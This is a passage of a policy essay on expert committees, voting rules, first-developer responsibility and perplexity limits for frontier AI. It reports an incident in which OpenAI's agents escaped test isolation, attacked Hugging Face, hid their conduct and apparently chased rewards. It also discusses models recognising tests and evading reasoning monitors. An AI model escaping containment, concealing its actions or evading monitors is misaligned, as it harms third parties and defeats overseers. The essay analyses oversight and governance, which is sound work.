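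A small committee whose members have different evidence may be worth more than a large one whose members have all read the same risk report. One member could run separate tests, another could examine the training records, and a third could study the model's internal workings. They could then share what they learned through discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually improves individual judgements but also makes them less independent, and a confident member with a bad argument can mislead everyone else.

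The theorem also applies only when a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the committee decides. "Can this model find unknown flaws in software?" has such an answer. "Is this model safe enough?" combines several factual questions with a choice about how much risk to accept, so a member who votes no may doubt the evidence or may be more cautious. If the committee votes on these questions separately, it at least shows whether its members disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

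### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to decide how much weight each expert deserves. An analyst asks the experts the questions that matter, whose answers nobody knows, along with "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers only the analyst knows. Experts answer each question with a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analyst scores them on calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match the true answers to the seed questions, and on information, which is how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and an expert with very poor calibration gets no weight.

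With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine of the true answers. An expert whose ranges contain only four is badly overconfident and may get no weight, however eminent. Volcanologists have used the method to judge the danger from an erupting volcano on Montserrat, and glaciologists have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. When researchers reanalysed old studies and set aside some seed questions as a test, combining the experts' answers with Cooke's weights usually predicted the true answers to those questions better than a simple average did.

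The method needs seed questions that resemble the real ones. Volcanologists can draw on centuries of eruptions, but there have been no AI takeovers to ask about. Short-term forecasts of AI progress are a poor substitute, because in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on them did not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

Performance weighting looks more useful for the smaller claims inside a safety case. Suppose a developer claims its monitoring software catches 95% of attempts at sabotage. Testers could plant a hundred attempts, ask each committee member beforehand how many the monitor will catch, and compare the answers with the result. After several rounds, the committee would know whose judgement of monitors to trust, though not who was right about a future model that can recognise a planted test.

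### What older committees could decide

In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee, chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, included several veterans of the Manhattan Project. All eight members present advised against the programme. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the weapon, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted that promise to depend on the Soviet response. In January 1950 President Harry Truman decided to go ahead.

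The committee had judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. American scientists tested a hydrogen device in 1952, though with a design nobody had thought of in 1949. Truman could reject the committee's advice without disputing its physics, because the advice also rested on a moral judgement about the weapon and a guess about what the Soviet Union would do. On those questions he had other advisers and answered to voters.

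Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 had more success, partly because they asked for less. Some had paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. The participants disagreed about how serious the danger was, and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, thought the restrictions unnecessary. The group still agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Scientists would do low-risk work in ordinary laboratories, use sealed rooms and weakened bacteria for riskier work, and put off the most dangerous experiments.

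The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976, and its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised on experiments and on changes to the rules. The committee's advice had force because institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing it. Companies that did not take the money complied voluntarily. As the work continued without the feared disasters, the NIH relaxed the rules. The worried scientists and the sceptics did not have to settle their original argument first.

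AI developers could copy the graded precautions, but the source of the committee's power would be harder to reproduce because frontier developers pay for their own research. Containment may also be harder because AI agents, unlike weakened bacteria, can look for a way out, and OpenAI's agents found one in July 2026.

Drug regulation provides the best figures on how often a regulator follows an advisory vote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a panel of outside experts, usually with some patient and consumer representatives, to vote on whether it should approve a drug, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's actions by November 2022 and found that 262 of them (88%) matched.

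The FDA followed the committee's positive votes far more often than its negative ones. It approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that received a positive vote, but also 20 of the 60 that received a negative one. Many of those 20 approvals came years later, when new evidence may have emerged. The median wait was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. The FDA rarely asked the committee to meet again to review any new evidence.

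The 88% figure does not prove that the votes changed decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may have predicted what the agency would do anyway, or that the agency may have organised meetings to get the answer it wanted. Divided committees are a better test of influence, and they seem to have less of it, leaving more of the decision to the agency that called the meeting. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) covered an earlier study of this pattern and gave the example of selinexor, a blood cancer drug that the FDA approved after advisers voted 8–5 to delay approval. In the later data, the FDA approved the drug after four of the five tied votes.

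An agency that can ignore a committee's advice can also stop asking for it, and the FDA now asks less often. It held 50 advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the agency held seven in 2025 and went against the committee's vote three times, compared with a 16% rate of disagreement between 2020 and 2024. Seven meetings are too few to establish a trend in disagreement, but the number of meetings has clearly fallen. The head of the FDA's drug centre said of panels that vote on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. After July 2025, the FDA held no meetings until 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

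Governments can also change who sits on a committee. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* cites three FDA officials who said that the White House now has to approve new committee members, a job that career staff used to do. An AI committee would face the same danger if the government it advised could replace its members whenever it disliked their advice. Fixed terms and public reasons for removal would help, but neither would oblige anyone to convene the committee.

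### AI committees in 2026

The existing and proposed AI committees differ mainly in what happens after they reach a conclusion. Most can only judge evidence.

| Committee | Who chooses the members | What it can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Countries and international bodies nominate an advisory panel; a chair leads the writers | Summarise research | Governments may use it or ignore it |
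| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | Summarise research and report on new developments | Governments may use it or ignore it |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Judge evidence and issue formal alerts | The Commission may investigate and act |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's non-profit board | Judge evidence, require safeguards and halt a release | OpenAI has to comply |
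| Microsoft–OpenAI expert panel (2025 agreement) | Not announced | Verify a claim to have built AGI | Contract terms between the companies change |
| Trump's ten-member committee | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the report, drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They do depend on the UK government for support. It commissioned the report, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the writers should explain where and why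 experts disagree, and they can record dissenting views.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate from governments and a more political origin. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations, and the United States was one of the two against. That opposition matters because most frontier developers are American. The panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy (UN News, 2026), so a government that opposes it can ignore its reports.

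The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026, with a disclaimer that the report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement kept weak claims out, but the panel also describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreements (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and Tucker and colleagues object that the report plays them down. They note that the panel has not explained what counts as consensus or how it decides when members disagree.

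This objection is persuasive. A finding that everyone accepts is useful to a government that knows little about AI, but a regulator considering a particular model mostly needs to know about the contested points. If 25 members thought an isolation method would work and 15 did not, a report limited to consensus would leave the method out, and the regulator might take the omission as a sign that there was nothing to worry about.

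Four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt members' integrity, but they criticise the panel for not publishing members' declarations of interests or the amounts it receives from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The panel could publish both with little difficulty, whereas excluding everyone with industry experience would remove expertise that is hard to replace, because few outsiders have worked with an unreleased frontier model.

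The study behind the MedCity News report found no statistically significant link between conflicts of interest among members of the FDA's drug committees and the agency's decisions to depart from their advice. This suggests that the FDA did not discount advice from conflicted committees, but the conflicts may still have changed the advice itself. In April 2025 the FDA announced limits on employees of the companies it regulates serving on its committees. An AI committee could adopt a similar rule and still call AI companies' employees as witnesses.

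Delay is a problem for any committee that waits for good evidence. The UN panel plans to report every year, while a full cycle at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six or seven years, but even annual reports are slow for AI. The UN panel's report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading models can complete doubled every four to seven months, so that length could double two or three times between reports. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma because governments need evidence to decide well, but may miss their chance to act by the time it arrives.

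The panel can also publish shorter thematic briefs. Its first, on the Hugging Face attack, appeared on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The experts called the agents' conduct malicious, partly because the agents tried to hide it, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026). They also concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, as Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported.

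Two months is quick for a committee of 40, but briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. This brief took a fairly firm position on an incident that also looks like an industrial accident, and a regulator would want it to explain both interpretations.

### Committees with power behind them

Unlike the UN's scientific panel, the EU's can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and, if the danger is serious enough, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. On the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

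An alert puts the experts' concern on record with the Commission, which can act on it but does not have to. Officials who ignored an alert would have to explain themselves if the model later caused harm. The Commission also chooses the panel's members. Its first call for experts, in June 2025, sought up to 60 people independent of AI providers.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, it can require safeguards and halt a release. It is less independent than the public panels because its members come from the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. When it became a board oversight committee in September 2024, its four members were a machine-learning professor, a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer. That mix may be good for judging a company's conduct, but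 it isn't a panel of AI specialists. Its power to halt releases also does not cover internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

Microsoft and OpenAI gave experts a different job in the agreement they announced in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research and its share of OpenAI's revenue depended on the panel's decision. The panel would have judged whether the system was capable, not whether it was safe. It would have had no agreed test for AGI, and two of the world's most valuable companies would have wanted opposite answers.

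Trump's proposed committee remains the vaguest of the six. He told reporters in September 2026 that "maybe 10 people" could "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump announces AI committee, renames technology 'super intelligence'*. The following month he created the Super Intelligence Force, which may or may not be the same body. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* named four leaders, and VietNamNet's *Ông Trump chọn Giám đốc Tình báo quốc gia Mỹ*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, named six more members, including Vice-President JD Vance and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The total of ten matches Trump's figure, but neither outlet said the force was the committee he had proposed.

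None of those ten people is an AI researcher, but the task force has asked scientists for advice. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that, after adopting its charter on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. The task force's own 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. Senator Mark Warner complained in October that nobody yet knew what authority the task force's leader would have, or whether the job would include setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

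### When the committee splits

A committee with real power needs a rule for close votes, and the rule can matter more than who the members are. Suppose 11 independent members must decide whether a model is dangerous, and each is right with probability 0.6. The table compares a simple majority with two rules that require eight votes, the smallest two-thirds majority.

| Rule | Safe models permitted | Dangerous models permitted |
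|---|---|---|
| A simple majority decides | 75% | 25% |
| Permission needs eight votes | 30% | 3% |
| A ban needs eight votes | 97% | 70% |

The members are equally competent under all three rules. Requiring eight votes to permit a model stops nearly all the dangerous ones, but it also stops most of the safe ones. Requiring eight votes to ban a model lets through nearly all the safe ones, but also most of the dangerous ones.

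The best voting rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each mistake would be. If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring eight votes for permission beats a simple majority only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. The ratio is probably well above 19 for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but it would be hard to argue that it reaches 19 for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice. Experts can help estimate the harms, but elected representatives have a better claim to decide how to weigh them. They should do so before a particular model comes up for review, because once the votes are in, everyone knows which rule would produce the answer they want.

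A supermajority gives much less protection against a shared mistake. If all 11 members wrongly assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and each therefore has a 70% chance of judging a dangerous model safe, the committee will permit that model 57% of the time even under the eight-vote rule.

Members may also vote tactically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a nine-member jury in which a juror believes the defendant is guilty. The juror reasons that one vote matters only if the other eight are split evenly. In that case four competent colleagues must see signs of innocence, so the juror votes to acquit. If everyone reasons this way, the jury acquits someone whom all nine believe guilty. Real jurors may not be so calculating, but a committee can reduce the temptation to vote tactically by asking each member for a signed judgement with reasons as well as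 a vote.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the UN panel aim for consensus on its final report, fall back on a two-thirds vote, and record dissent. This is sensible for approving a text, since the panel can redraft a report that fails. A committee that approves AI models also has to specify what the company may do before the committee decides. If the company can keep using the model internally while the experts argue, a split committee has in effect permitted internal use.

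### Work that needs no agreed theory

Defenders of expert committees can fairly argue that members can do much of this work without agreeing on how AI will turn out. At Asilomar, biologists who disagreed about the danger still agreed on precautions. A committee on AI could be at least as useful by explaining where its members disagree and why. For example, it could report that seven members trust a model because of its training, while four trust it only because it is still weak. A regulator would then know to ask again when the model becomes more capable.

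Experts can also reject bad evidence without agreeing on what the truth is. METR's reviewers did so when they judged the evidence inadequate for Anthropic's February 2026 estimate of the risk from automated research. Drug advisers do it when they vote to wait for a trial. Daval and colleagues describe a case in which advisers advised the FDA to defer approval of a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, and the agency granted it only after the trial results came in. The advisers needed only to recognise that the company had not yet shown that the drug worked.

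A committee that demanded a test for hidden aims in a very capable model might wait indefinitely if nobody knows how to run one. It can set more exact requirements for the narrower claims in a safety case. Before an internal hacking test, for example, it could require the developer to show that copies of the model cannot communicate, let outsiders try to break the isolation, and stop the test if they succeed. A committee that had insisted on this check would not have needed to predict what OpenAI's agents did once they could communicate, which few experts would have foreseen.

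## What would it mean to make the first developer to reach a threshold responsible for safety?

The first-developer proposal would make the first project to reach a capability threshold responsible for safety at that level, because that developer has direct access to the model. A committee can ask for a demonstration that copies of the model cannot communicate, but it has to rely on the developer, who alone has the copies.

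The proposal has no standard statement, but parts of it appear in a promise OpenAI made in 2018, a strategy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shared in 2017, and Amodei's account of why Anthropic builds frontier models. In its strongest form, the argument is that specialists don't agree on how a very capable system would fail, and may not agree before somebody builds one. The project that builds it can study the actual system and, if it is well ahead, has time to stop and do the safety work properly. So everyone should know in advance that whoever builds such a system first has to make it safe before anybody goes further.

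### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose that in March a company finishes training a model that can do AI research unaided, and that its nearest rival will have one in July. What happens next depends on the company's responsibilities.

| Version | What it requires | Powers the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| The company must prove safety before going on | It may not build a stronger model until it has shown that this one is safe | None over its rival; whoever judges the proof can permit or stop |
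| The company must pay for the safety work | It funds research, testing and security for models at this level | None |
| The company decides the standard for those who follow | It writes the tests that the rival's model must pass in July | Setting the standard, and probably judging the evidence |
| Rivals stop competing and help | The rival ends its own project and lends staff and computers | In practice, permitting or stopping, because nobody else is building |

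The effect of requiring the first developer to prove its model is safe depends on who judges the proof. If its own board does, the developer has roughly the powers it has today. If a government agency does, the developer must supply the proof, but the agency decides. Either way, a good proof for that model would not show that a rival's later model is safe, because the rival will have trained it differently.

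Drug regulation already makes the developer of a new drug pay for the trials, and makers of generic copies later rely on the results. In return, US law keeps the copies off the market for some years. If the first AI company to reach a threshold had to fund safety research without a similar reward, it would do better to arrive second and use the research for free. But the obvious reward, a period as the only company allowed to use AI at that level, could be far more valuable and far more dangerous than a drug monopoly. A levy on all frontier developers would avoid this problem, but it would no longer make the first one specifically responsible.

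A company that writes the tests for its rivals still needs someone else to enforce them, since it cannot inspect or fine a competitor. It would also know which tests its own model passes. If rivals agreed to help the leading developer, and competition law allowed it, the race could end without a new law. But this arrangement would concentrate the most power in one company, which alone would decide when to build the next model.

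### Why start with whoever is ahead?

Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at each stage of improvement. Nobody can fully test for the dangers of a new level of capability before one developer reaches it, and at first only that developer can run the tests. This is a strong reason to do the testing inside the leading company, but a weaker reason to let the company decide what the results mean. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a great deal without any authority over OpenAI's models.

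A lead also gives a company time to work on safety. If it is seven months ahead, it can spend four months on that work and still be three months ahead, provided its rival keeps going at the same speed. A rival that learns from the leader may slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Among other things, they learn from the outputs of American models and adopt methods American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap might not change much. This reasoning applies less well between OpenAI and Anthropic, because each does its own frontier research and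 would keep advancing while the other waited.

Naming one party makes it harder for everyone to leave the job to someone else. Under the White House accord, no company has to solve a problem that all of them will meet at the next level, such as how to monitor a model that reasons without writing its reasoning down. If the first company to reach that level had to solve it, officials, courts and the company's own staff would know whose job it was.

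The proposal also seems to avoid the need for specialists to agree on foundations first. The Statement on Superintelligence demands broad scientific consensus in advance, whereas the first developer would only have to show that one existing system is safe. This is an advantage for narrow claims that outsiders can test, such as whether copies of a model are isolated. It helps less with judging whether a model is well aligned. Anthropic and METR had existing models to discuss in 2026 and still gave different reasons for thinking the risk was low. Building the system first gives specialists something concrete to examine, but the dangerous system will already exist if they still disagree.

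### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In April 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no products, it published a Charter warning that the last stage of developing AGI might become a race that left no time for safety. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better than even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

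This was an unusually generous promise, but OpenAI would decide when it applied, by judging for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to building AGI. The promise also works only if one project is clearly ahead. When two companies each expect to build AGI soon, each can honestly deny that the other is about to get there first.

Two later OpenAI proposals do not repeat the promise to help a rival that gets ahead. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which chief executive Sam Altman wrote with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, describes two ways to coordinate the leading companies. Governments could set up a joint project that many of these companies would join, or the companies could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would eventually answer to an international authority,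 similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay they published for OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman favoured competition among many successful companies over a race with a "sole winner".

Anthropic seems to have been ahead for part of 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. OpenAI kept competing. It had no clear duty to stop, since a company can lead by a few months without being about to build AGI first. Its Charter named no test that could have settled the matter.

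### What a project would need to deserve the role

In 2017, MIRI's Yudkowsky drafted *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (published in 2022), a list of what a project should have before anyone trusts it to build AGI. He asks for trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, and enough money, staff and computers. The project must be able to keep its research confidential and protect it from spies and thieves. Its researchers also need the habit of looking for ways their own safety plans could fail.

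Under MIRI's 2017 strategy, which a colleague quoted in the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, such a project would build an aligned AGI with just enough ability for a small set of science and engineering tasks. It would use the AGI to develop a technology that ended the immediate danger from AI. Humanity could then take its time over harder decisions. The project would need enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would also have to understand the system well enough to explain which problem each part was working on and why the parts were safe together.

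No developer can give such an explanation for today's frontier models. MIRI thought no project met its conditions in 2017. Even Anthropic saw more to do on security in late 2026. Tech Trenches reported that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its models better against theft.

A capability threshold selects for speed, so the first developer to reach it may be the one that spent least on security and testing. This is tolerable if the first developer only gains duties, since a careless company needs them more than a careful one, but it is a serious flaw if that developer gains power over everyone else.

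Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, he argued that neither a handful of coordinated projects nor a handful of major governments could stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later", unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it. If he is right, a first developer that made its own system perfectly safe would only postpone the catastrophe until a less careful developer caught up. People who expect safety methods to spread quickly, or who think the danger is smaller, need not accept this, but they still have to explain why the second developer would use the first one's methods.

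### Leading by example

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that other companies will copy good practices if they see them succeed, which he calls a "race to the top". A careful company publishes safety techniques that others can use, and its reputation attracts employees whom its rivals also want. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

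Amodei argues that all this works better for the leading company, which can push others harder to improve. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In his argument, the leader has influence but none of the five powers. He doesn't think influence is enough, since he outlines a law in the same essay.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. The added speed outweighs the benefit of those practices if they still fall far short of what the danger requires. Amodei also grants that a developer can set an example to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for being in front. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of its training progress that companies normally keep secret. Microsoft soon released a comparable figure and Anthropic published its own on 4 December,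 though the three companies had not first settled who was ahead.

### Perplexity

The measurements were of perplexity, which OpenAI wants developers to use as a common metric. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicted the actual next tokens in text it had not seen during training.

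If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

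−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

For the two models above, that gives about 1.39 and 0.69. Lower is better. Pachocki's figures come from tests on OpenAI's internal code:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
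| The next stage | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

The improvement looks small. GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the model that began producing new mathematics gave it about 47%. But Pachocki argues that small gains in prediction have repeatedly brought abilities that nobody had planned. Ordinary tests go out of date as models master them, but loss has remained useful since the early GPT models. It also measures progress the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

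He expects that AI could, as early as 2027, produce a burst of discoveries about how to train models, much as it recently did in mathematics. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. Developers should therefore agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

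Altman and Brockman extended this to a series of thresholds, where developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

OpenAI's limits would bind every developer that reaches them, so they differ from the proposal to make the first developer responsible. In practice, the leader would still carry an extra burden, because it would reach the limit first, have to wait there while others caught up, and have the strongest reason to fund the missing research. If the milestone is a general advance, such as a better kind of monitor, one company's success might then allow every developer to proceed.

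Diario TI pointed out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The milestone is also undefined, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Choosing the number would be difficult. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale. If the limit were 0.70, nobody could say in advance whether the danger began there or at 0.60, or had already begun.

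### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. During reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. This can make a model far more capable without changing its loss.

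Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

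A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Anthropic's version of the index includes internal tests, so outsiders cannot compare its scores directly with public ones, as *Over eight months of progress in two* explains. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too wide for that to matter much. Pachocki had also already admitted that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

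Kaplan also worries that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, they would rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach agents to chase scores, as the agents behind the Hugging Face attack seem to have done. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

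Anthropic's own tests give some reason to think pretraining is the less troublesome stage. Its automated misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models grew larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家. Kaplan cautions that models also became better at recognising tests. He accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, where a text-reading monitor cannot detect it, which is the problem that concerns OpenAI.

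Computing power is no better as a single measure. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the level at which California's law starts to count a model as frontier AI. He would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up research and bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's.

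Developers could also manipulate a model's measured perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could make subtler changes to its data or training method, and it might not be clear whether these counted as cheating.

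Larsen and colleagues raise the more serious problem that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. Somebody could steal the unused methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose, and progress would jump. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because it would slow development somewhat and other limits could follow.

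That conclusion seems right for a limit that applies to everyone. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and a limit can be useful even if it applies to some models too early and others too late. The conclusion works less well for deciding which developer came first. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so if two companies had built them, each could have claimed to be the leader or denied it.

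### Comparing one company with another

The same prediction can also produce different perplexities. Suppose two models each give a 16-character text a probability of 1/256, but one company's software divides the text into four tokens and the other's into eight. The first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2, though neither predicted the text better. Measuring bits per byte removes this difference because it divides by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. A probability of 1/256 amounts to 8 bits, and the text takes 16 bytes at one byte per character, so both models score 0.5.

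The companies would still need to use the same test text. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because OpenAI let it use the same test set and the two companies divide text in the same way. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 model scored 0.819, close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic used its own data and units, so outsiders can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily produce a shared test set. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

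A common test might show which developer is ahead but not by how much. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same size. Eight points on a capability index might be a large advance at one level and a small one at another. The case for relying on the leader assumes that the leader has time to spare, so regulators would need to estimate its lead in months. That depends on how fast the rival is improving as well as how capable it is now.

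### Secret models and close finishes

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. A reading of Anthropic's graph in *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the newer model about eight points higher, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. According to Amodei, the company had been holding Mythos back since February, so a March ranking of developers by their public models would have missed it.

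Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. It proposes that the companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. These figures would help, but they would not by themselves establish when a model crossed a threshold. Giving outsiders access does not guarantee that the public learns what they find. METR studied Anthropic's research, for example, but Anthropic heavily redacted the study.

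The consequences of being first would affect what a company reveals about its model. If the first developer had to pay for everyone's safety research, a company near the threshold would have reason to test late, or to use tests that understate the model's ability. If the first developer could write the rules for its rivals, the same company would want to announce early and use tests that overstate the model's ability. An outside assessor would have to guard against either distortion while relying mostly on evidence from the company.

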